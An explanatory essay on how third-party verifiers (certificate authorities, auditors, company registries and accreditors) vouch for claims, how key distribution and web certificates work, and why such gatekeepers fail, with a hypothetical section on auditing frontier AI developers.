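# Certificate authorities, auditors and registries as third-party verifiers of high-stakes technology, and how they fail

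## What a verification intermediary does

A verification intermediary is a third party that checks a claim about one party so that others can rely on the result without checking the claim themselves. Certificate authorities do this for websites, audit firms for company accounts, and product certifiers for machinery and medical devices. AI is beginning to have such intermediaries too. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) cites a New York City law that calls for an independent auditor to test certain automated hiring tools for bias, and the EU AI Act, which provides for outside bodies to certify some high-risk systems.

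People need intermediaries when they deal with strangers. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) compares asking a friend to deliver a package across town with paying the post office to do it. Relying on the friend depends on morals and reputation between people who know each other. Trust in the post office is impersonal and rests mostly on laws and security technology, and only this kind of trust can support a global delivery company. Trust in verification intermediaries is also impersonal.

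Suppose a customer opens her bank's website and is about to type her password. The bank is the *subject*, the party that someone else vouches for. The customer, or the browser that checks for her, is the *relying party*. A certificate authority acts as the intermediary between them. It has checked that the bank controls the web address and has issued a statement to that effect. A statement that someone has checked a claim and found it true is an *attestation*.

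Suppose the same bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, an example that Langenbucher works through, and hires an outside firm to test whether the model discriminates unlawfully. The bank is again the subject, and the firm is the intermediary. The relying parties might be the banking supervisor and, less directly, the applicants, who have no access to the model and could not test it themselves. The British standards body BSI introduces the international terms for such work in *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*. A bank that tests its own model makes a first-party check, and a buyer who inspects a supplier's product makes a second-party check. An intermediary is a third party, neither seller nor buyer.

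### Keys and signatures

The website case depends on some cryptography, and three ideas are enough to follow it.

A *shared secret key* works like the combination of a safe. Two people who know it can lock and unlock messages that nobody else can read. The difficulty is that they must first agree on the key over a channel where no one is listening.

A *key pair* removes the need for that secret meeting. The bank generates two mathematically related keys, publishes one (the public key) and keeps the other (the private key) secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, and nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but the customer has to know that it belongs to the bank. Van Oorschot's textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021) explains that if an opponent substitutes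 his own public key for the bank's, the customer will encrypt her password with it and the opponent can decrypt the password with his private key.

The third idea is the *digital signature*, which uses the key pair in the other direction. The owner of a private key computes a value from that key and a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

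A digital certificate is a short statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a named subject owns a given public key. The customer's browser checks the signature with the authority's own public key, which it must have obtained separately, usually along with the software.

### Four kinds of claim

Intermediaries make different kinds of claims, and a relying party who mistakes one kind for another can be harmed even when every claim is true.

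A *certificate authority* vouches that a particular key belongs to a particular name. Van Oorschot is explicit that it does not vouch for the character or integrity of whoever has that name.

An *auditor* claims that a system, a set of accounts or a course of conduct meets a standard, and the meaning of that claim depends heavily on the standard. In the United States, the firm that tests the bank's loan model would measure it against the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the EU, it would use the AI Act and a consumer credit directive with a rule similar to the American one, and it could well reach a different conclusion about the same model.

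A *registry* records that a party exists and has declared certain facts. This doesn't mean that anyone has checked those facts. Before a reform that began to take effect in March 2024, Companies House, the British company register, generally accepted the documents it received and put them on the public register "with limited verification", according to its *Then and now* (2025).

An *accreditor* claims that an auditor is fit to audit. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project that follows the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, says the accreditor attests to the assessing body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The companion entry, *Certification*, uses "certification" for third-party attestations about everything else. In the loan example, the accreditor has never looked at the loan model.

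An auditor's fitness is also limited to certain kinds of work. Langenbucher observes that a financial auditor's licence covers general fitness to perform audits, whereas under the AI Act the state designates an outside certifier (a "notified body") specifically to assess compliance with that Act. An accounting firm that moves into AI audits may hold a valid licence that it earned for other work.

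The certificate authority has the easiest question to answer of the four. To check that an applicant holds a private key, it sends a fresh challenge, the applicant responds using the key, and the authority checks the response against the public key. Software can do this in moments, the answer is yes or no, and a second authority would get the same answer. Confirming an organisation's legal name takes more effort, because someone has to establish that the applicant may act for it, but the question still has a factual answer. Identity can change, such as when a thief copies a key or a company sells its domain name, but the change happens on a specific date, though the authority may learn of it late.

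Whether the loan model treats applicants fairly is much less clear-cut. The auditor has to choose which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use and how large a gap to tolerate, and two competent auditors can choose differently. Financial auditing is far older but has a similar problem. Langenbucher notes that accounting principles can leave management considerable discretion, which auditors cannot fully control. An audit's findings can also become outdated, because the bank may retrain the model a week later or a different population may start to apply for loans. The AI Act allows for this by setting conditions for withdrawing a certificate when a notified body later finds that a system no longer meets the requirements.

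Errors also come to light differently. If a certificate authority certifies a thief's key as belonging to a bank, the bank has strong reason to complain once it finds out. A loan applicant rejected by a biased model may know only that she was turned down.

### Identified, registered and dangerous

A company could sell a medical advice chatbot that sometimes recommends lethal doses and still have a valid certificate for its website. Its entry in the company register could be complete and accurate, and its directors could be who they claim to be. An accredited auditor could have found that the way the chatbot stores patient data meets the relevant standard.

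No intermediary in this example made a mistake. The certificate authority was right about the key, the registry about the company, the auditor about the data and the accreditor about the auditor, but nobody examined the doses. A patient who takes the padlock in her browser, the register entry and the audit certificate as three signs that the product is safe is mistaken, because each confirms something else.

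Van Oorschot makes a comparison with passports. A border officer can accept that a passport correctly identifies a traveller and still refuse entry, because recognising the document and admitting the person are separate decisions. Unlike the officer, users of other attestations often do not understand this distinction. For example, the old British company register's website carried a notice that Companies House did not verify the accuracy of filings. *Getting Companies House in order*, a report by the consumer organisation Which?, nonetheless found that 29% of more than 1,400 members surveyed believed the register checked directors' identity documents. Just over half of those respondents had used the register to look into a company. The sample was not random, but members of a consumer organisation are probably more careful than most people.

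The law has since moved closer to what those members believed. Companies House announced that directors and people with significant control over a company must verify their identity from 18 November 2025. The registry therefore does some identity checking, which makes an entry better evidence that a real person runs or controls the company. But a verified person can still run a dangerous company, so the check would not make the chatbot's patients any safer from the doses.

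They would, however, know whom to sue, and a court or regulator would know whom to pursue. A correct identity also ensures that an audit report attaches to the right firm. A safety audit is of little use to a relying party who cannot tell whether she is dealing with the company that passed it. Conduct claims therefore depend on identity claims, but verifying a firm's identity is not a substitute for verifying its conduct.

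### What keeps a gatekeeper honest

Relying parties who cannot check the subject can seldom check the intermediary's work either, so they need another reason to believe it. The classical reason comes from the law of financial markets, where the intermediary is called a *gatekeeper*. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's definition of a gatekeeper as "a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors". The auditor is the standard example. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* explains that such professionals pledge their own reputations to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify.

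Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered these intermediaries as a means of enforcement and asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. A gatekeeper prevents misconduct by refusing to cooperate, which is most effective when the client legally needs the gatekeeper's approval. A registry that accepts every filing in proper form cannot prevent misconduct this way, so not every verification intermediary is a gatekeeper in this sense.

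Schneier counts reputation among the informal supports of trust, which scale less well than laws and technology. Gatekeepers help reputation work at a larger scale. An investor who could never learn the reputations of thousands of companies can learn those of a few audit firms, and each firm has much to lose by lying for one client because it serves many. Laby's *Differentiating Gatekeepers* summarizes the traditional theory, which assumes that a gatekeeper is a rational actor for whom the expected liability or reputational harm from letting misconduct through exceeds the benefit of the fees.

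In symbols, let *F* be what the gatekeeper gains by approving a false claim, *p* the chance that the falsehood comes out, *R* the future business it would then lose, and *L* the damages it would pay. Honesty pays when

*p* × (*R* + *L*) > *F*.

In a hypothetical case, a client offers a firm $1 million for a clean report, and exposure would cost the firm $50 million in business and $10 million in damages. The firm should refuse if the chance of exposure is above one in sixty. If the client offers $20 million, perhaps as consulting contracts, the firm should refuse only if the chance is above one in three.

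Every term in the inequality can change in a way that weakens a gatekeeper's incentive to verify honestly. Langenbucher collects the objections to relying on reputation: for many kinds of gatekeeper the market cannot reliably observe failure even afterwards, which lowers *p*, and one client's fees can outweigh the stake in all the others. Partnoy goes further and treats reputation as an asset that a rational firm will run down whenever that earns more than preserving it. Coffee argues that roughly this happened before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. During the 1990s the expected liability costs of going along with managers fell while the benefits rose, and companies had to restate their earnings more often. The timing fits the theory but does not show how much the gatekeepers contributed, because executive pay was changing in the same decade. Partnoy, who accepts most of Coffee's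 account, gives particular weight to stock options, whose limited downside encouraged managers to take chances.

Liability is the second support, and both Partnoy and Coffee wanted more of it. Under a negligence rule, a gatekeeper pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays whenever the claim it certified proves materially false, so a court need not decide how much care was enough. Partnoy proposed that gatekeepers bear at least a set percentage of the client's eventual liability. Coffee preferred to cap the gatekeeper's liability at a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from that client, partly because damages after a large fraud can bankrupt an audit firm. Critics answer that auditors who cannot tell honest clients from fraudulent ones will charge both for the average risk, which may drive honest firms away. This objection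 weakens as auditors get better at detecting fraud, which liability is partly meant to encourage.

The third support is the licence. A public body decides in advance who may act as a gatekeeper, supervises those it admits and can shut them out. This depends on the supervisor's competence rather than on investors noticing a failure or victims winning a lawsuit. Legislators have tended to favour this approach after scandals. The United States responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit. After the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability to their own clients and removed them for gross negligence, but gave outside investors no new right to sue. Langenbucher notes that neither country adopted strict liability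 of auditors towards third parties.

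## The argument that pairwise trust grows with the square of the number of parties

One argument for intermediaries is that if everyone has to establish trust with everyone else separately, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of parties and soon becomes impossible in a large group. The argument comes from cryptographic key management, where the count is exact, and is looser when applied to other kinds of trust. A customer who cannot check her bank's key has a separate reason to use an intermediary, which applies even if she is the bank's only customer.

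### Counting the pairs

Suppose *n* people each want to be able to exchange private messages with any of the others. Each person has *n* − 1 possible partners, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) partnerships in all. But this counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the parties use shared secret keys, each pair needs its own key, because anyone else who knew the key could read the pair's messages.

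| People (*n*) | Keys each person holds | Keys in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 499,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 499,999,500,000 |

A newcomer needs a new key for each existing member, which means six keys in a group of six and a thousand in a group of a thousand. Doubling a large group therefore roughly quadruples the total number of keys.

In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), the paper that proposed public keys, Diffie and Hellman used this count to explain why existing methods could not serve a large network. They called it unrealistic to expect two business people who had never met to wait for a courier to bring a key before they could talk privately, and equally unrealistic to arrange keys for all pairs in advance.

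An undergraduate thesis at MIT looked at what this would mean for the users. Kohnfelder (1978), in *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem*, pointed out that each member of the group would have to hold *n* − 1 keys and that every one of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys would have to travel over a secure channel. After that, someone would have to keep track of every copy, reliably destroy the old ones and replace any key that an enemy might have seen. (A textbook page, O'Reilly's *Key Distribution*, has each user keeping a table of about *n*² keys. That overstates the burden, since a user needs only the keys for her own conversations.)

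In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (1978), Hellman wrote that a system with a million subscribers would have almost 500 billion possible keys, and that the cost of distributing them would be prohibitive. Encryption was becoming very cheap, and he expected a chip for the new American encryption standard to soon sell for about $10. But keys still went by courier or registered mail, so distributing them had become one of the main obstacles to secure networks. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988), Diffie put the figure for a network the size of the North American telephone system at twenty million billion keys, which corresponds to about 200 million subscribers.

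### A central key server

The first remedy did not need public keys. Each user shares one long-term key with a central server, which hands out a fresh key whenever two users want to talk. A million users then need a million long-term keys instead of nearly 500 billion. The best-known version is in Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, which credits earlier work for the basic technique. If Alice wants to talk to Bob, it works as follows:

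1. Alice sends the server her name, Bob's name and a number that she has not used before. She doesn't encrypt this message.
2. The server looks up Alice's and Bob's long-term keys and makes up a new key for this conversation. It sends Alice a reply that only she can decrypt, containing her number, Bob's name, the conversation key and a sealed packet. The packet contains the conversation key and Alice's name, and only Bob can decrypt it.
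3. Alice checks the name and the number, then forwards the packet to Bob.
4. Bob opens the packet. He now has the conversation key and the server's word that it belongs to a conversation with Alice. He sends her a number of his own, encrypted with that key.
5. Alice subtracts one from Bob's number and returns the result, encrypted with the same key. Bob takes this as evidence that Alice is there now and that nobody is playing back an old recording.

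The server's reply needs to include both Bob's name and Alice's number. If it left out the name, an intruder could change the first message to ask for a key shared with himself, and Alice would unknowingly talk to him. If it left out the number, an intruder could send Alice an old reply and make her reuse an old key.

The server creates conversation keys only for pairs that communicate, so the hundreds of billions of other possible pairs use no resources until they need a key.

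Two other researchers, Denning and Sacco, however, pointed out a flaw in the protocol. A thief who obtained an old conversation key and a copy of the sealed packet could send the packet to Bob again and answer his challenge, because Bob could not tell how old the packet was. In *Authentication Revisited*, Schroeder, Gifford and Needham acknowledged the criticism that an enemy could keep up this pretence indefinitely, and discussed a solution. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Provably Secure Session Key Distribution*, later made it a requirement that the loss of one conversation key should compromise only that conversation. Many related protocols had also contained errors, so the paper defined security mathematically and presented a protocol with a proof that it met the definition. A central server reduces the number of keys, but it also makes every conversation depend on one procedure, so a mistake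 in that procedure affects all the users.

Diffie objected to key centres for a more basic reason. Cryptography appealed to him because it let two people communicate without having to trust anyone else. He saw little point in unbreakable ciphers if users had to share their keys with a centre open to "burglary or subpoena". By his own account, this conviction kept him from rediscovering the key server and helped lead him to public keys.

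### What public keys changed

With public keys, each person needs one key pair for all her conversations, so a group of *n* people needs *n* public keys. Kohnfelder noted that these keys do not have to travel over secure channels.

An attacker could still replace Bob's key with another, so Alice cannot simply ask him for it over the network. She has to get it from a source she already has reason to believe. If everyone got keys from their owners in person, the group would again need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 meetings, although the participants would no longer have to keep what they exchanged secret.

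Diffie and Hellman suggested a public directory. In Kohnfelder's account of this Public File, each user registers once, in person, and receives the directory's public key, so *n* users need *n* registrations. When Alice later asks for Bob's key, the directory sends a signed answer, and she checks the signature with the key she received at registration. The public-key protocol in Needham and Schroeder works similarly. The server signs a message containing Bob's name and public key, but does not need to keep it secret. Alice must already have the server's correct key, because anyone who could give her a false one could impersonate the server.

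Public keys therefore kept the intermediary but changed its job. The key server held everybody's secrets. The directory holds none of them, and its work is to attest that a certain key belongs to a certain name. (Kohnfelder's own contribution, the certificate, let users carry the signed statement with them, so that nobody had to ask the directory each time.)

### The premises and their weak points

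The same reasoning appears outside cryptography whenever someone argues that many parties cannot all check one another and should therefore rely on a third party. Stated generally, it has four premises:

1. Most pairs of parties may need to deal with each other.
2. Each pair has to establish trust separately.
3. The cost of doing so does not fall from one pair to the next.
4. One check by an intermediary can serve every relying party.

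Real networks are sparse, in that most people deal with only a tiny fraction of those they could deal with. This weakens the claim that most pairs may need to deal with each other. Hellman mentioned that the chain of command limits the number of connections in an army. If each subscriber only ever talks to 50 others, the number of keys grows in proportion to the number of subscribers, not with its square. A million subscribers then need 25 million keys, which is one twenty-thousandth of the number needed to connect every pair. The usual answer is that nobody knows beforehand which 50 each person will need. That is a good answer where strangers must be able to deal with each other immediately, as on a telephone network or the web, but a poor one where a few weeks' delay does little harm, because the parties can then set up each relationship when they want it. Sparseness still doesn't make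 the problem disappear, and Hellman added that distributing keys had been a major problem even for the military.

With secret keys, each pair must establish trust separately. Alice and Bob cannot use the key that Bob shares with Carol, because Carol could then read their messages. Evidence about conduct can be shared, however, so a manufacturer that has inspected a supplier's factory can tell another manufacturer what it found without a formal intermediary. Engineers have tried this for public keys too, in a "web of trust" in which users vouch for people they know. Informal sharing works best in small groups whose members know how careful each other's checks are. In a larger group, the second manufacturer may not know whether the inspection took a day or an hour, or whether the first has a reason to make the supplier look good. Informal sharing also means that nobody has agreed to take responsibility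 if the information is wrong.

Cryptography supplied the best counterexample to the assumption that each pair requires a constant amount of work. Besides public-key encryption, Diffie and Hellman proposed a method by which two strangers can agree on a secret key over a public channel, by exchanging numbers from which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work out the key. Hellman estimated in 1978 that the strangers' calculation would take several seconds. The number of possible pairs stayed the same, but a pair no longer needed a courier. The total work is the number of pairs multiplied by the work for each, so a very large number of checks may be no trouble if each takes very little work. Finding out who was at the other end remained difficult. Audits fall somewhere in between. A company that has already answered one customer's security questionnaire can answer the next more easily, but a second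 team of outside inspectors has to repeat much of the first team's work.

One objection to the idea that a single check can serve every relying party is that relying parties ask different questions. Everybody who uses Bob's public key wants to know whether it is Bob's, but the people who rely on a chemical plant's safety certificate may have different questions about the plant. An insurer may want to know the likely cost of a fire, while a neighbour wants to know what the smoke would contain. If an intermediary has to examine the plant again for each of them, centralising the checks saves much less work.

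The other objection is that trust doesn't pass automatically from one party to another. If Alice trusts the directory and the directory vouches for Bob's key, she can accept the key only if she trusts the directory on that question. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on what she will use the key for. Kohnfelder thought that a Public File could not work where the stakes were very high, such as a single directory for all the world's diplomatic communications. No body exists that every government would trust to run it. Counting the pairs shows how much work a centre trusted by everyone would save, but a group of rivals may have no such centre.

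### The price of a centre

An intermediary also increases the damage a single breach can do. If 1,000 people share keys in pairs, there are 499,500 links between them. A thief who steals one key exposes one link, and a thief who copies every key on one member's computer exposes 999, or 0.2% of the total. If the same people use a central key server and someone subverts it, all 499,500 links are in danger.

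The two networks can differ in this way even when their average losses are equal. Suppose that each pairwise key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and that the central server also has a 1% chance of being subverted. The expected number of exposed links is 4,995 in both cases. If the thefts are independent, the network with pairwise keys loses roughly that many links every year, while the network with the server loses nothing in most years and everything in about one year out of a hundred. The server therefore loses less on average whenever it is harder to subvert than an ordinary key is to steal. It may well be harder, since it can afford guards and specialists that ordinary users cannot, but it is also a far more rewarding target, so attackers will put more effort into it. A community that could absorb small losses every year may also be unable to survive one total loss.

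The damage from a compromised centre depends on what the centre holds. An intruder who copies the long-term keys from a Needham and Schroeder server can decrypt the server's replies, including any he recorded in the past, and use the conversation keys inside them to read old messages as well as new ones. An intruder who takes over a public-key directory gets no private keys, so he cannot read what he recorded earlier, but he can hand out false keys and impersonate anyone from then on. As Kohnfelder warned, he doesn't need the directory's signing key for this if he can tamper with its records.

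Dividing users among several servers limits the damage if one is subverted. Needham and Schroeder planned for several servers, each with its own clients, so that what they called a "shoddy authenticator" could not affect conversations between the clients of other servers. Suppose ten servers divide the 1,000 users equally. Subverting one endangers the links among its 100 clients and between those clients and everybody else, a total of 94,950 links, or 19% of all links instead of all of them.

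Needham and Schroeder also describe an earlier proposal by Diffie and Hellman in which every user registers with every server, so that the servers can check one another and a single corrupt server does less harm. With 1,000 users and ten servers, this takes 10,000 registrations instead of 1,000, which is still only about a fiftieth of the 499,500 keys needed if every pair shared its own. A large network can therefore get a good deal of protection against a corrupt server and still need far fewer registrations than pairwise keys.

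### Six AI developers and forty relying parties

None of these papers is about AI companies, and the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that six frontier AI developers, companies whose models are at or near the most capable level, have agreed on certain safety practices, and each wants assurance that the other five are following them. Six developers form 15 pairs, and each member of a pair has to inspect the other, so 30 inspections are needed. Large companies could manage that, though it would be a nuisance, so with only six parties the growth in inspections is not a convincing reason to create a new institution.

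If 40 relying parties, such as insurers, large customers and governments, each want to check all six developers, they need 6 × 40 = 240 checks. With a single intermediary there are 6 + 40 = 46 relationships, one with each developer and one with each relying party. In general, *m* subjects and *k* relying parties need *mk* checks without an intermediary and *m* + *k* relationships with one. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of parties only if both groups grow together. If the number of developers stays at six, doubling the number of relying parties only doubles the number of checks, to 480.

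The figure of 46 understates the saving because only six of the relationships involve examining a developer. The other 40 involve reading the result and deciding whether to believe it. But the figure holds only if all 40 relying parties accept the same intermediary and ask the same question. If they had eight different questions, and each required a separate examination of every developer, there would be 48 examinations instead of six. If each developer hired a different auditor, each relying party would have to judge six auditors, which would bring the total back to 240 judgements. An accreditor whom everyone trusted could reduce that number, but would add another link to the chain.

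The number of pairs does not seem to be the main reason for an intermediary here. Suppose there were only one developer and one customer, say a hospital. The developer would probably still refuse to let the hospital's staff inspect its unreleased models and security arrangements, and the hospital might have nobody who could understand them. Both would have reason to bring in a third party that can keep secrets and employs the right specialists. If there were instead 240 pairs, but anyone could do the check in a minute with public information, nobody would need an intermediary.

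Confidentiality and scarce expertise are therefore the stronger reasons. The six developers have plenty of experts who could inspect a rival's work, but each developer would have to reveal confidential information to five competitors. The 40 relying parties are mostly not competitors, but many of them would lack the experts, and a developer that gave all 40 access would risk a leak from each of them.

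The total effort is the effort of one examination multiplied by the number of examinations. If a serious examination took ten specialists a month, 240 examinations would take 200 years of specialist work, and six would take five years. If such specialists are rare, the 240 examinations will not happen, even if the relying parties want them.

An AI auditor that the developers chose because it could see what they would not show each other may end up holding confidential material from all six. In that respect it would resemble the key server more than a public-key directory, which can do its job without knowing anyone's secrets. A thief who broke into the auditor could learn more than by breaking into any one developer. The auditor could reduce this risk by working on each developer's premises and taking no copies away, but it would then have less evidence to show if someone later disputed its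 conclusions.

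## How certificate authorities replaced pairwise key exchange

Users of Diffie and Hellman's public-key directory had to consult it before each new contact, which Kohnfelder thought would be a nuisance. A user who received a call from a stranger would have to break off, ask the directory for the stranger's key and resume, which would take two lines or two calls. The directory would also be large and therefore hard to update securely, and its equipment would be expensive because it had to withstand tampering. His certificates avoided all this because the directory signed its answer about each user once, in advance.

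### The signed certificate

A certificate in Kohnfelder's scheme contains a name, a public key and an authenticator, which the directory computes from the other two with its private key. When Alice wants to talk to Bob, he sends her his certificate. She applies the directory's public key to the authenticator and checks that the result matches the name and key in the certificate. She does not have to contact the directory or trust the line the certificate came over.

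For this to work, certificates must have three properties:

1. Any user can read a certificate and verify that the directory created it.
2. Only the directory can easily create or modify a certificate.
3. The directory creates certificates only for the names of users and the keys that go with them.

The second property includes the word "easily" because perfect protection is impossible. Since anyone can test a certificate, a forger could keep trying possible certificates until one passed. There must be so many possibilities that this would take far too long.

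Mathematics can supply the first two properties, but the third depends on the people who run the directory. A correctly signed certificate can still attach Bob's name to an intruder's key. Kohnfelder acknowledged that an enemy who subverted the directory could make it issue bogus certificates. He argued that certificates neither increased nor decreased the directory's powers, because the same enemy could make an ordinary directory give false answers. He seems right about what an intruder could do, but less so about how long the damage would last, since nobody can recall every copy of a false certificate the way the directory can correct a false record.

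The directory's only remaining duties were to keep its private key secret and never certify the same name twice. Users never had to come back after registering.

### What happens when a browser connects

On the web, certificate authorities do the directory's work. When a customer opens her bank's website, the bank and an authority have already done most of what is necessary:

1. The bank generates a key pair and sends the authority the public key and its domain name, say bank.example.
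2. The authority sends back a random value. The bank puts it in the domain's entry in the domain name system, the internet's public address book, which only someone who controls the domain should be able to do.
3. The authority looks up the value from several points on the internet, so that an attacker who tampers with the network near one of them is less likely to fool it.
4. The authority signs a certificate that binds the domain name to the bank's key.

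This is one of several methods of *domain validation* allowed by the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers. The Forum has been retiring the weaker methods. For example, an authority may still email a code to an address such as admin@bank.example, but not after March 2028.

When the customer connects, the bank's server sends its certificate. Her browser has probably never encountered the key that signed it. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava explain in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, a study of the web's certificate system as an institution, that authorities keep their most important keys, the root keys, offline in physically secure places. The authorities use a root key to certify intermediate keys, which sign the certificates of websites. The server therefore sends the intermediate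 key's certificate too. The browser checks the signature on the bank's certificate with the intermediate key, checks the signature on the intermediate certificate with the root key, and looks for that root in a list it already holds.

Van Oorschot lists the other checks. At every link, the browser confirms that the certificate is within its validity period, has not been revoked, and has restrictions that allow this use. One restriction determines whether a key may sign further certificates. Without it, the bank could use its own key to sign a certificate for a fake version of any other website. The browser also compares the name in the bank's certificate with the address the customer is visiting, since a valid certificate for another site would be no evidence about this one.

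The server must also show, during the connection, that it holds the private key matching the certificate. Certificates are public, so an impostor could send the customer a copy of the bank's.

The chain ends at a root certificate, which is signed only with its own key. Anyone can create a root and sign it this way, so the signature gives no cryptographic basis for trusting it. Trust in the root depends instead on whoever put it on the list of trusted roots.

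### Who chooses the roots

Privacy-Enhanced Mail, an early attempt at secure email that another standard later replaced, had a single root for everybody, and every copy of the mail software contained that root's public key. The web has no single root. A few software makers each run a *root programme* to decide which authorities' roots their software will trust, and the resulting list is a *root store*. This partly avoids Kohnfelder's problem that no directory could serve all the world's diplomats, because nobody has to agree on one authority at the top. But each user depends on every authority in the list, including those she would never have chosen.

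In *Tracing Your Roots*, Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021) investigated how many independent lists there are. They took the 200 most common identifiers that browsers and other programs sent to a large content-delivery network during ten minutes of traffic. They could identify the root store for 154 of the 200, and all 154 traced back to three programmes: those of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser (34% of the 200), Apple (23%) and Microsoft (20%). The percentages are rough because they count software versions rather than people and come from a short sample, but the concentration in three programmes is clear.

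Many of the other lists are copies. Android, the main versions of Linux in the study and the programming platform NodeJS all took their roots from Mozilla, although Mozilla warns that it does not promise to consider anyone else's needs in its decisions. The copies were often out of date, in some cases by almost two years, so a decision at Mozilla could take a long time to protect the people who relied on them.

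There are now four large programmes, since Google formally established one for its Chrome browser in 2022. Before that, it relied mostly on the operating system's list. Grindal and colleagues list six programmes, but they count Oracle and its product Java separately. In July 2023 they found just under 250 root certificates in Microsoft's store, down from more than 300 in 2016. Apple had nearly 150, down from slightly over 200 in 2014, and Mozilla had about as many as Apple. Fewer than half as many organisations owned these roots, because one authority can own several.

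The programmes' standards differ. Mozilla asks the public to comment on each proposal to admit or remove an authority and makes authorities disclose their unrestricted intermediate certificates. When Ma and colleagues compared the lists, 30 roots appeared only in Microsoft's. The owners of 11 of these had applied to Mozilla, which rejected seven, and the other four gave up after critical review. Ma and colleagues concluded that Microsoft had a lower standard for trust, though they noted that the programmes serve different users and need not match. The same website certificate can therefore be valid on one computer and produce a warning on another.

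The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements set a common minimum for certificate authorities. The Forum describes itself in *About the Baseline Requirements* as a voluntary gathering, and it has no legal power to make anyone comply. It says the rules bind authorities only once the makers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them. The Forum revises the rules often, with ten new versions in 2025. A draft of version 2.2.9 of its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) went out for review in August 2026.

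Browser makers cannot watch an authority at work, so they depend on outside auditors. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, audits must cover the whole time an authority issues certificates, and no audit period may exceed a year. The auditor must be independent of the authority, employ people who understand the technology, and carry at least $1 million of professional liability insurance. It also needs either a licence from WebTrust (an audit scheme that began in the accounting profession) or accreditation to audit against European standards. The authority must publish the report within three months of the end of the audit period, or publish a letter from the auditor explaining the delay. The report must identify the keys covered and the criteria applied.

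Between audits, the authority must test a random sample of its certificates every quarter, covering at least 3% of those issued since the last sample. A government-run authority may use an internal audit scheme instead if its own policy requires one and the scheme covers the same requirements or uses comparable published criteria.

The rulebook has headings for the auditor's relationship with the authority and for the action to take when an audit finds a deficiency, but there is no text under either. The audit gives the root programmes evidence, and each must decide what to do about it.

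### A padlock on a fraudulent site

Suppose a thief registers the domain bank-secure-login.example and copies the bank's home page onto it. He controls this domain, so he passes the authority's test and gets a certificate. A customer follows a link to the site from a fraudulent email. Her browser checks the certificate's chain, dates and name, finds them all correct and displays a padlock. She types in her password, and the browser encrypts it and sends it to the thief.

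The authority has kept every promise it made. When it issues a certificate, it warrants that it had a procedure for verifying the applicant's right to the domain or control of it, followed that procedure, and described it accurately in its published policy. The warranty does not cover the applicant's intentions. If the authority complied with the rules, it may also refuse to pay for losses beyond those its policy specifies.

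The certificate also does not establish that the person who controls a domain is its rightful owner. Grindal and colleagues observe that someone who takes over a domain by fraud would pass validation like anyone else. The domain check may also be old, because since March 2026 an authority has been able to reuse one for up to 200 days and then issue a certificate that lasts up to another 200. On its last day, a certificate may depend on a check from 400 days earlier. By March 2029, the limits will fall in stages to 10 days for reusing a check and 47 days for the certificate, which reduces the maximum to 57 days.

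More expensive certificates involve more checking. For an organisation-validated certificate, the authority confirms the organisation's name and address, for instance with a government agency or a reliable database, and checks that the applicant is authorised to act for it. For an extended-validation certificate, it also verifies by hand that the organisation legally exists, operates at the stated address and has exclusive control of the domain. These checks would stop a thief who claimed to be the bank, but perhaps not one who had set up a company with an innocent-sounding name. An authority that relies on a company register also inherits the register's errors, such as those the old Companies House system let through.

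A more basic weakness is that most users cannot tell these grades apart. Van Oorschot notes that phishing sites with domain-only certificates get the same closed lock as honest sites, and that it is unclear what extended validation adds for users unless browsers communicate the difference better. A bank can pay for the most thorough check, and its customers may still trust a phishing site just as much.

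### Vouching without an authority

In a web of trust, users do the vouching themselves. The best-known one is that of PGP, an email encryption program from 1991 whose design reflected a wish to give individuals power against central control. The best way for Alice to get Bob's key is to get it from him in person, originally on a floppy disk. She can also download the key and compare its short fingerprint with one printed on his business card.

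Alice cannot meet everybody, so PGP lets her name acquaintances as trusted introducers. If she trusts Tom fully, her software accepts any key he has endorsed. If she trusts him only partially, it might also require an endorsement from a second partially trusted introducer. Alice decides whom to trust, and Tom's mistakes cannot harm people who have never relied on him, directly or through others. A group of friends can set this up without fees, companies or equipment. Kohnfelder had already made a similar suggestion that users give one another copies of the magnetic cards that held their keys, which would protect them even from an enemy inside the computer network.

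But the method is hard to use. Alice has to decide whether a key is Bob's, whether to endorse it for other people, and whether Bob is careful enough to introduce strangers to her. Most people don't know enough to tell these decisions apart. If Bob's key is stolen, he must warn everyone who might rely on it, including people who received it through introducers he has never met, and he has no dependable way to reach them. PGP also worked poorly with popular email programs.

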